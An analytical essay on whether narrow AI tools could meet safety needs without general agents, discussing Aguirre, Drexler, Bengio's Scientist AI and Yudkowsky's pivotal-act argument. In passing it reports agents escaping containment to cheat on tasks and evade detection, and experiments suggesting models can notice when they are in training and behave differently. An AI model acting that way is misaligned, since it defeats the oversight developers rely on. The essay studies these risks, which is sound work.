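# Whether narrow AI systems could meet strategic safety needs

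## What narrow systems are and which safety needs they might meet

A narrow AI system can do one kind of task or work in one domain, however well it does so. A program that only plays chess is narrow, and so is one that only proves theorems or reads X-rays. The leading AI companies put most of their effort into general models, which are competent across many domains, and general agents, which are general models that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. Many researchers fear that such agents could escape human control or give attackers new weapons. Some of them hope that narrow tools can provide the protection society needs without anyone having to build general agents. Others think the tools are too weak for that, too limited in scope, or already out of date.

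The dispute matters because protection is one of the reasons companies give for building more general and more capable AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the need for defensive systems against other AI is the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He makes the argument reluctantly, and he also asks for extreme caution and hopes for voluntary slowdowns. If narrow tools could provide the defense, his argument would no longer hold. Companies would still have other motives, such as the scientific progress and economic growth that OpenAI expects from very intelligent machines.

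OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposed that AI take over most of the research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. They held that "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains would be enough, and they expected such systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones. By "narrower" they meant successors to OpenAI's language models, working without unrestricted access to the internet, rather than anything as narrow as a chess program. They conceded that even the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous without proper alignment. By 2026 OpenAI's stated first priority included building an automated AI researcher.

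### Narrow systems, general models and general agents

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a current narrow system, a theorem prover built at Charles University in Prague. It works with Lean, a proof assistant in which people or programs write mathematical proofs in a formal language and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks them. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) explains that researchers enter every step of an argument and the software verifies it down to the most basic axioms of mathematics. The kernel checks only whether each step follows by the rules, not whether the theorem is interesting or useful.

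NanoProof starts from a statement already written in Lean. A neural network takes the list of goals still to prove and generates a tactic, which is a command such as "argue by induction". Lean runs the tactic immediately. If the tactic is invalid, the program discards it. Otherwise, Lean returns any remaining goals. Induction, for example, leaves two goals, the base case and the inductive step, and the program can search for a proof of each separately. The same network also estimates how many more layers of proof each goal needs, which steers the search toward promising branches. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

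On MiniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate problems, NanoProof proved 50.8% of the test problems with 16 attempts at each. Kripner and Straka cite a much stronger prover, Seed-Prover, which scored 99.6%. Its developers started from a large language model, as did those of the other leading provers, so the best tools for this very narrow job are already built from general models. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small search programs can keep up with large models when both use the same amount of compute.

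Such a prover is attractive because nobody has to trust it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs from AlphaProof, a stronger system of the same type, as being as reliable as the axioms themselves, because the Lean kernel verifies every proof. That is right about what the kernel has checked, but other software around it can still go wrong. Kripner and Straka found that the interface between their program and Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported each finished proof as standalone Lean code and verified it again.

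Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a general model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two settled two unsolved questions about black holes, designed three working electronic devices and helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Nobody trained a separate system for each of these jobs.

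The same model can also serve as one general agent or as many. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using general tools and a shared database. Like NanoProof, the team produced a proof that a computer can check, but its task required coordination that NanoProof's search does not. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to about 129 pages and relied on many earlier results, so agents that formalize it have to divide the job, determine what depends on what and build on one another's output.

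Confined general models are an intermediate case that causes much of the confusion in this debate. They are general models that their makers have set up and restricted to do one job. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes a commercial example, Google's CodeMender, which finds and repairs security flaws in software. CodeMender runs on a general model that the customer can choose, and Google adds instructions, security tools and skills that direct the model to this job. It scans a body of code, builds an attack on any flaw it finds, and runs that attack in an isolated environment to confirm that the danger is real. It then writes and tests a repair, which a developer reviews and approves before it enters the code.

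CodeMender contains a general model that keeps its other abilities, but its setup limits what the model can do, so it looks like a narrow tool to its users. OpenAI's "narrower" research assistants of 2022 are also confined general models. Anyone who plans to rely on such systems still needs somebody to train general models, though they may not need general agents.

How tightly a narrow system is confined depends partly on what the model can reach. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have made for AI agents, distinguishes tools that give agents access to a constrained environment, such as a single piece of software, from those that give access to an unconstrained one, such as a web browser. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. The study used a language model to sort the tools, and the model's labels agreed with those of human experts 72% of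 the time, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance.

The border between narrow and general is also blurred. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) treats a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, and by that measure CodeMender is fairly narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes models that predict the structure of diverse kinds of molecules as general-purpose because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. Under the definition used here, which is based on the range of domains, those molecular models are narrow and the model inside CodeMender is general.

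### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

"Narrow" and "general" describe only one way in which AI systems differ. In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre distinguishes three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can have a lot of one and little of another. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chess program beats every human player but has no other skill, while a small language model will attempt almost any question and get many of them wrong.

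Generality and intelligence come largely from training, whereas autonomy depends heavily on how people set a system up. Fable 5.2 has little autonomy when it answers one question at a time. The 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem ran an early version of the same model and had far more autonomy. A company can therefore restrict the autonomy of a capable general model, while another user runs the same model without those restrictions.

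Aguirre worries about AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines full artificial general intelligence as a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, and he considers such a system uncontrollable. He would have society build "tool AI" instead, which stays under human control because it does not combine high levels of all three. Narrow systems can qualify, but so can a general model that acts only on request. The argument for tool AI is therefore broader than the argument for narrow systems, and evidence that theorem provers fall short does not by itself refute it.

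### What the tools would have to do

A strategic safety need is something that people, with or without the help of AI, must do to avoid an AI-related catastrophe. Five needs come up repeatedly in arguments about narrow tools:

- Alignment theory requires an explanation of how training shapes an AI system that is good enough to predict what the system will do in situations unlike any it has met.
- Empirical alignment research requires experiments on real models, to find out which methods of training and monitoring work and where they break down.
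- Secure software requires finding and repairing the flaws in important programs before attackers can use them.
- Biological defense requires preventing, detecting and treating outbreaks of disease, including diseases that somebody has engineered.
- Good decisions about AI require governments and companies to judge correctly, and in time, how dangerous their systems are and when to slow down.

Pachocki touches on all five. He says his field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, which is how models apply what they have learned to new situations. He therefore thinks being able to test alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves. He also sees limited time to use the best available models to improve the security of critical systems. He lists engineered pathogens among the possible risks from AI and wants shared safety standards to govern the pace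 of development.

The needs call for quite different kinds of work. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 post in which Leike wrote that most time spent on empirical alignment research resembles time spent on ordinary machine-learning research. Such research involves writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, a much wider range of activity than proving a given theorem.

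Two techniques will matter for several of these needs. One is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Testing tries a program on some inputs, while a proof can cover every input the specification allows for. The protection is only as good as the specification, however. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof assistant will confirm it. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot for a sorting program, but a similar one is much harder to spot in a statement of what a powerful AI system must never do.

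The other technique is interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. It exists because developers don't write these networks line by line. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the network performs well, which produces a system whose workings the developers did not design. In an interview with Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compares the process to growing something. Companies mostly judge the resulting model by giving it a task and watching what happens. Interpretability researchers look inside, for instance to find which parts of a network respond to a concept and how the output changes when they alter those parts. Pachocki likens this to neuroscience, in that researchers discover small mechanisms but still lack a description of the whole that they can fully understand.

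### Whether tools help and whether a strategy can rest on them

People who ask whether narrow systems can make AI safe may want to know whether these tools can make some safety work faster or better, or whether a safety strategy could rely on them without general agents. A single useful result is enough to show that the tools contribute. A strategy, however, has to meet every indispensable need in time, so one serious gap can make it fail.

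A company might want a proof that its new model will never try to disable the software that monitors it. A prover like NanoProof, or a far better one, could prove many of the smaller mathematical claims about the monitoring software, and engineers would not need to check those proofs by hand. But the prover needs a statement in Lean to start from, and nobody knows how to write one for the central claim. Someone would have to define "try to disable" as a mathematical property of the numbers that make up the network, then show that this property captures what the company is afraid of, even in situations that nobody has foreseen. That requires a theory of generalization, which Pachocki says is missing and thinks nobody is likely to develop soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, even a prover that never failed could not give the company the guarantee it wanted, and a strategy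 that depended on the prover would fail.

A strategy that relies on narrow tools can also rely on human researchers. If they worked out the missing theory themselves, the same prover might be the only AI they needed to finish the job. A strategy that rules out general agents but accepts confined general models can use those models to write code, read the scientific literature and propose candidate specifications for people to judge. People would have to do all of that work if the strategy allowed only systems like NanoProof.

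## The case for relying on tools instead of general AI

Tools would have much less to do if the law banned the AI they would otherwise have to defend against. Anthony Aguirre assumes such a ban in *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of his *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would have governments "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and let companies build almost everything else. Tools would then not have to defeat a superintelligence, and alignment researchers would not have to finish before a competitor launched one. A ban that worked would also weaken Pachocki's argument for training smarter models quickly.

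Aguirre claims only that tools are enough for now. He accepts that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

### What Aguirre would permit

Aguirre worries least about systems that have only one of the three properties, such as an auction bidding bot, a small language model or AlphaGo, which plays only Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous. One example is a very intelligent "oracle" that answers questions on any subject but takes no action, which Aguirre would permit if people made a major effort to manage the risk. He would also permit general systems at human rather than superhuman level. He doesn't claim that tools are safe, only that they aren't unsafe by nature, which makes them more like a chainsaw than a pet tiger.

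Developers could also combine tools into larger systems. For example, one model could propose drug molecules, an ordinary program could check them against known poisons, another model could predict how they bind to a protein, and a chemist could read the results at each stage. Aguirre accepts that some components may be black boxes, as long as none comes close to AGI. The whole system could be highly general and highly capable, and people would keep control because they could follow what passes between the parts. He admits that AI components might communicate more efficiently in forms that people can't read, but says human understanding should take priority. Such systems may also take more engineering than one enormous network, but he expects legal limits on computation to make the enormous network impractical.

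Aguirre wants a guarantee for any system that acts on its own, meaning a numerical probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already calculate and publish figures such as the mean time between failures. For AI, he hopes to get close to zero failures through mathematical proof, for example by proving that a person can always shut a program down. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre expects AI-powered proof software to extend this to much more complex programs and perhaps to AI itself, an ambition he shares with advocates of "guaranteed safe AI".

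Aguirre thinks people who gave up AGI might "lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefits. Some of the most capable systems are narrow and need relatively little computation. By his figure, AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, took a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. He argues that nuclear physics already has nuclear physicists, who would gain enormously from better tools. In his footnotes, he adds that driving is nominally a narrow task, yet a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. He therefore expects many tools to fall between narrow and general. Developers might spend half their computation on general training and half on superhuman skill in a small range of tasks. Such a tool would be a general model with a specialty, so his strategy still depends on general models.

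### Waiting, and the race with China

Aguirre would wait even if AGI could bring some enormous benefit that tools cannot, because the benefit would still be available later and rushing could lose everything. He concedes that some cures would be delayed and calls this a real drawback. Some patients would die in the meantime, so his argument works only if delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by enough to outweigh those deaths. Researchers would also have to learn during the pause how to end it safely. If Pachocki is right that a theory of generalization is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI, they could spend decades without learning this.

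Many people in national security reply that a rival would not wait. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark addresses this objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which argues against the "entente" strategy he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RAND Corporation. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and use its lead to gain military superiority. Tegmark calls the result a suicide race rather than an arms race. He argues that both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, because the winner can't control what it has built.

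Tegmark's premise is that people will probably build AGI before they learn to control it. He noted that most alignment work trained models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI to be a hybrid of language models, long-term memory, databases and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

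A government that rejects the premise will see an ordinary arms race and have good reason to try to win it. A reader who replied to the essay pointed out another underlying disagreement, over whether permanent authoritarian rule is a greater danger than loss of control. Someone who thinks it is may accept considerable risk from their own side's AGI to prevent an authoritarian state from building AGI first.

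Tegmark proposes going "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines more loosely than Aguirre does, as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards. Like an unapproved drug, AGI would be barred until its developers could supply a quantitative safety guarantee. Because Tegmark considers uncontrollable AGI an extreme risk, his standards would cover its development as well as its sale. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow.

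The comparison with drugs is limited. A country can protect its citizens from an unsafe drug by banning it, whatever its neighbors allow, but a domestic ban can't protect them from an AGI that someone builds abroad. Self-interest might persuade each government to restrain its own companies, but the two rivals would still have to cooperate to protect their citizens from other countries' companies.

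### A security program in place of a race

Aguirre would replace a "Manhattan Project" for AGI with an Apollo program for trustworthy and controllable systems. He thinks a Manhattan Project would hardly speed up American AI, since companies already invest at full tilt, but would provoke China into starting its own. His program has four parts:

- Hardware security would build mechanisms into AI chips, along with the infrastructure to use them, so that governments could manage the computing power behind advanced AI.
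- Formal verification would give people ways to prove that an AI system has a particular feature, such as an off-switch, or lacks one.
- Software rewriting would use AI tools to recode existing programs, on a national scale, into a form that people can verify as secure.
- Public investment in science would fund research that uses AI, through a partnership of the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

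The chips matter most to his strategy because they would help enforce the ban that everything else depends on. Rewriting software would directly serve one of the strategic safety needs, secure software, and would reduce society's attack surface, the routes by which an attacker could do harm. No item on the list specifically addresses engineered diseases, although the science program could. The tools don't have to be narrow, since a confined general model such as CodeMender can repair code.

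### Generality without a general agent

Aguirre credits the idea of modular systems partly to Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI research and development as a set of tasks that AI can increasingly automate. Once enough of them are automated, people who need a new ability can have existing AI services develop a system that provides it. Each new system adds to the available services, which can eventually cover almost any task without any single one being a general agent. These services can also produce agents, but progress doesn't depend on them. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler went as far as to write that "automated service development is general intelligence".

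Drexler called his model mostly descriptive and only partly prescriptive. The description has proved partly accurate. Companies do sell AI as services, but one general model now often provides many of those services.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, accepts a single general system but does not want it to be an agent. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he pointed to recent incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed an alternative, the "Scientist AI". The paper divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent about any subject, have no goals, and do nothing except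 estimate probabilities. This design is not narrow. Drexler's typical component does one job, whereas a single Scientist AI should answer questions about medicine, war or another AI system's plans.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

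In the same month LawZero published its safety case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a process with three stages:

1. Software labels the training text. If a website claims that a supplement cures colds, the data record that someone made the claim, not that the claim is true.
2. The predictor learns to explain those records. It estimates whether the supplement works and weighs other explanations, for instance that the author sells it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Without that rule, a system could learn to publish election forecasts that make themselves come true.
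3. A guardrail checks each answer before release. It asks the predictor how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The team's central worry is that training could still produce a dangerous predictor, one that keeps underestimating harm so that bad answers get past the guardrail. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how well they fit the training objective, and prove that

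probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the share by a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that underrated the danger of flattery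 might make thousands of these errors at once, so *R* could be far larger.

The proof takes only a few lines once the team assumes that *C* is finite. It is harder to show that both quantities are small, and nobody can compute either one directly. Experiments could show that *R* is too large but could not by themselves certify that it is small. The team also has no finished algorithm for labeling the text, and it leaves testing its assumptions on real systems to future work. LawZero has given reasons for confidence but has not yet supplied the number that Aguirre's standard requires.

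LawZero has also reported experiments on existing language models. Its researchers masked parts of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, while the model read a particular sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Developers sometimes mask activity in a similar way during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training and behave accordingly. This gives some support to Bengio's distrust of current systems, but it doesn't show that his proposed replacement will work.

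### The law, autonomy and Aguirre's "maybe"

The case for relying on tools is more convincing if governments can stop AGI. Aguirre would require developers to account for the computation they use, set hard caps on computation for training and operation, impose strict liability on anyone who combines all three dangerous properties, and regulate other systems according to their risk. He thinks these rules could be enforced because only a few companies make the specialized chips, but he says the political and social will is missing. If the law failed to prevent AGI, tools would have to stop whoever built it, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that narrow tools are too weak for that.

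As a fallback in Bengio's plan, if companies build agents despite the danger, a Scientist AI could judge each action that an agent proposes and block the harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues say that such a guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the agent, so its builders would have to keep up with the leading companies. Their short-term version would adapt an existing frontier model. A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The team therefore also wants guardrails, security, legislation and treaties. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes agents built on top of the predictor from its safety case, but describes them as a current direction of research.

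Aguirre's permitted systems have the same weakness. In a footnote, Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Later experience supports him, since Fable 5.2 can either answer single questions or run a large team of agents. Composite systems are also general and capable by design, so their safety depends on limited autonomy. A company removes that limit if it replaces its human reviewers with another AI component to save time.

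Supporters of relying on tools have some answers to objections. Aguirre suggests training systems with little ability to plan ahead, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Drexler replies that a collection of services is not one mind with one goal, and that by the time strongly self-modifying agents appear, the world will probably already have services at a superintelligent level. Those services could help defenders, though he warns that they could also make dangerous agents easier to build. None of these measures prevents a determined owner from adding autonomy, so they can only supplement the law.

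Aguirre answers "a clear…maybe" to the question of whether people can manage powerful tools even if the ban holds. He would restrict public releases because tools could give a malicious person the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists, and users can strip the safeguards from any model released for modification. He thinks tools are probably manageable as long as they stay comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025, but the leading models have since moved well beyond that. He accepts that human institutions might fail, but doubts that more powerful AI would help except by taking charge. That is a good reply to someone who wants to hand control to AGI. It is a less persuasive argument against a stronger tool that leaves people in charge and repairs software faster than attackers can break it, and a hard cap on computation could rule out that tool as well.

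## The case that narrow systems are too weak to prevent catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that any AI tool weak enough to be harmless is too weak to protect people from a dangerous AI that somebody else builds. He doesn't deny that tools can be useful, but he asks what would stop a later developer from building a system that kills everyone.

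### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other actors will soon be able to build dangerous AI. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will have the same ability.
2. Safety therefore needs an act that stops them. A developer that builds only harmless systems does nothing to restrain a careless one. While only a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act.
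3. A system able to perform a pivotal act is not safe through weakness. If people could manage the act with their present abilities, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. The system must therefore work out things that its builders can't, and a system that capable could also do great harm.
4. So no weak pivotal act exists. Nobody will find a task that is easy enough for a harmless AI and also powerful enough to stop all the others.

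In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares a safe but weak system to a sponge, which won't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He compares a system that could stop the rival to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* similarly argues that developers can already build AI that won't destroy the world, and that the hard part is building one that is "safe and relevant".

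His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. Tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over the world, and he thinks an AI that directed them would be needlessly difficult to align. He uses the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to stop every other developer. When somebody proposes an alignment method, he asks whether it would work on a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He also admits that he chose an act he could disown, because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable.

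The example shows why a theorem prover falls short, but it can't show by how much. If the least demanding sufficient act were to help two governments enforce a ban on large data centers, the necessary AI might be far weaker than anything that could burn GPUs. Yudkowsky rules this out with the word "mild", but he gives little evidence for it beyond the fact that many people have failed to name an easier act.

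### Byrnes's objection to tools

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that a useful tool would be deadly. He suspects that tools would be safer than agents, but he rejects them as a solution because they would not be powerful enough to deal with what he calls the big problem, which is that sooner or later another research group will build a dangerous agent.

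One of Byrnes's examples is a "mathematician AGI" that knows all about mathematics and nothing about the real world. Its builders would hope that a system unaware of people could not try to deceive them. Byrnes doubts they could keep it unaware, since a system able to examine its own workings might guess that somebody had designed it. Even if they could, he doesn't know what they would do with it. It would produce many interesting proofs while another group went on building an agent.

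Byrnes makes a similar point about isolation. Developers could seal a superintelligent program in a box at the bottom of the ocean, switch it off after a while and burn the box unopened. That would be safe, but nobody would pay for a program they couldn't use. Once people read the program's output and build what it describes, it can affect the world through them. He still recommends isolating new systems during training, because isolation may reduce the risk somewhat even though it can't solve the whole problem.

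His pessimism about tools also depends on the belief that agents can produce new ideas and inventions and tools can't. The black-hole results from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 don't settle this. Both models can run as agents, so their success doesn't show what a model without goals or autonomy could have discovered. A better test would give the same model the same problems twice, once as an agent and once as a system that only answers a scientist's questions.

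Even if Byrnes is wrong about invention, he could still be right about the other group, because even a brilliant tool that cures diseases doesn't prevent anyone from building an agent. The tool's owner would have to use its discoveries to develop protection that works against the agent, or to give the other group a reason to stop.

### How fast dangerous AI would spread

Nobody has yet built an AI that can destroy the world, so Yudkowsky's two-year figure remains a guess. But advanced AI has spread beyond one developer. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists six American companies that have made safety commitments to the government: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

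Access to chips can affect how fast a country develops AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under license, and that China is probably many years behind in making its own. He was defending his government's policy, so he may be overstating China's lag. He also says that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, so weaker chips haven't kept China from building models that worry US officials.

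A longer lead over rivals would help a tools-only strategy by giving defenders more time to prepare. They would still need to prepare, because Yudkowsky's argument depends only on rivals catching up eventually.

### One decisive act or many partial defenses

Yudkowsky assumes that preventing catastrophe requires one very large act. Society usually protects itself with many smaller measures, such as repairing software, watching for outbreaks and controlling dangerous materials. None of these would stop a developer from building AGI, but together they might prevent an AGI from doing irreparable damage.

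Suppose three defenses each stop nine out of ten attacks and fail independently, so that one attack in a thousand gets past all three. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 0.5% if rivals make five attempts, but 63% if they make a thousand. Partial defenses therefore work much better when few actors can attack. These figures also understate the risk, because an intelligent attacker would look for an attack that all three defenses miss rather than pick one at random. The variety of possible attacks makes this harder to prevent.

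For Yudkowsky, even one success may be fatal, since a civilization can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He also thinks delay only postpones the deadline. But partial defenses could give researchers time to solve alignment, or governments time to reach an agreement. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* restates Yudkowsky's reasoning at the request of the philosopher David Chalmers. It treats a pivotal act as one way to gain as much time as researchers need, and accepts any other way of pausing AGI development. In that version of the argument, safety requires a long enough pause, and several modest measures might provide one.

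The partial defenses would still have to last until the pause began or the research was finished. A tool that protects hospitals for a year is valuable, but a strategy can't depend on it if alignment takes ten years.

### Whether power requires breadth

Yudkowsky offers two reasons to think that a system strong enough for a pivotal act would be dangerous. He argues that abilities carry over to similar tasks, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He also argues that developers can train a narrow skill safely only where failure does little harm. A theorem prover can make millions of bad attempts because a proof assistant rejects them. Developers could not train a system to burn all GPUs through a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice. The system would have to apply what it learned in safe practice to a task it had never practiced, which takes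 broad ability.

AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, shows that the spillover has limits. It surpassed people at its task without becoming able to write malware or plan a persuasion campaign. But AlphaFold never had to overcome an opponent. A system that must stop determined rivals has to deal with whatever they try, and each possible response requires another skill. Yudkowsky's reasoning is therefore strongest for acts against people who resist, and weak as a general claim about science.

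Drexler and Aguirre suggest that several narrow tools might together supply the needed breadth, with people reading what passes between them. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* warns that people who carry information between the parts of a system don't necessarily understand what it implies. A team could approve each step of a design for a new machine and still fail to see what the finished machine would do. The tools would need to produce plans that people can fully understand, and it's uncertain whether plans that simple would be powerful enough.

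Another gap in the argument is that it treats the act as something one company does to others. Yudkowsky says people can't solve the problem now because the other developers oppose them and are roughly as capable. But a government has powers over companies that no competitor has. It can inspect their data centers, seize their chips and prosecute their executives, all without a superhuman plan. Yudkowsky has given good reasons to doubt that a weak AI could stop every rival on its own, but he has not shown that governments couldn't stop them with the help of weak AI.

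### If governments restrict general AI

Yudkowsky himself grants that restraint by the powerful actors would lift the deadline if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. Rivals would then not gain the ability to build dangerous AI, so nobody would need a pivotal act to stop them. The premises of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also allow for "global coordination breakthroughs", though its author thinks these are very unlikely to come in time.

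Much of Yudkowsky's disagreement with Aguirre is therefore about whether governments can make a ban work in every country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that rival states hesitate to restrain themselves because a state that stops may fall behind one that secretly continues. If each could check on the other, both might accept limits they would not accept on trust.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three fairly concrete tasks for inspectors: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are authentic.

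A rough calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that a modern AI chip managed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in practice. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years. Inspectors could largely ignore small clusters, but they would have to find a large one within weeks.

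Operators might also lie about what a known cluster is doing, for example by saying that it was answering customers' questions when it was training a forbidden model. Inspectors could then pick some of the recorded work at random, repeat it on chips they trust and compare the results. A mismatch wouldn't prove cheating, though, because the same model can give slightly different outputs when it runs twice on the same input. Inspectors could also add up all the recorded work to see whether it accounts for everything the chips could have done, but some operations appear in the records more than once, which complicates the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to handle these problems, detect hidden backdoors in chips and protect whistleblowers from their own governments. It arranges the checks in six layers because each has weak points that the others may cover.

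Software is harder to control. If a new algorithm cut the computation needed for a given ability to a tenth, 10,000 chips could do in 29 days what had taken 100,000 chips, and the run would stay below the treaty's limit. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher therefore argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computation. He lists 28 ways to check on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants, intelligence gathering and reviews of companies' training code. Some aren't ready for use, and he thinks others may prove undesirable. Inspectors would be most likely to detect research that needs large experiments, since those require data centers, but ideas that researchers can test on a few machines would be much easier to hide.

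Narrow tools could help verify an international agreement on AI development. A confined general model could search training code for forbidden methods, and other software could look for gaps in a data center's records. Most of the proposed checks, however, also depend on access, trustworthy hardware and people willing to report violations. Better AI can't give inspectors the right to enter a building. Once a violation is detected, a government must still be willing to punish the violator or shut down its computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses whether highly capable AI would defeat the checks. That possibility is a good reason to put them in place before anyone has such a system.

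### Restrictions in late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, then still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

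The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the kind of restriction in Yudkowsky's exception. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require limits on how quickly capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop frontier models. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Yudkowsky expects five more developers to catch up with the first dangerous one in just over 18 months.

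Aguirre complained that the political will for restriction was missing. There are some signs of change. The draft has a Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. But passing a law takes far more support than this.

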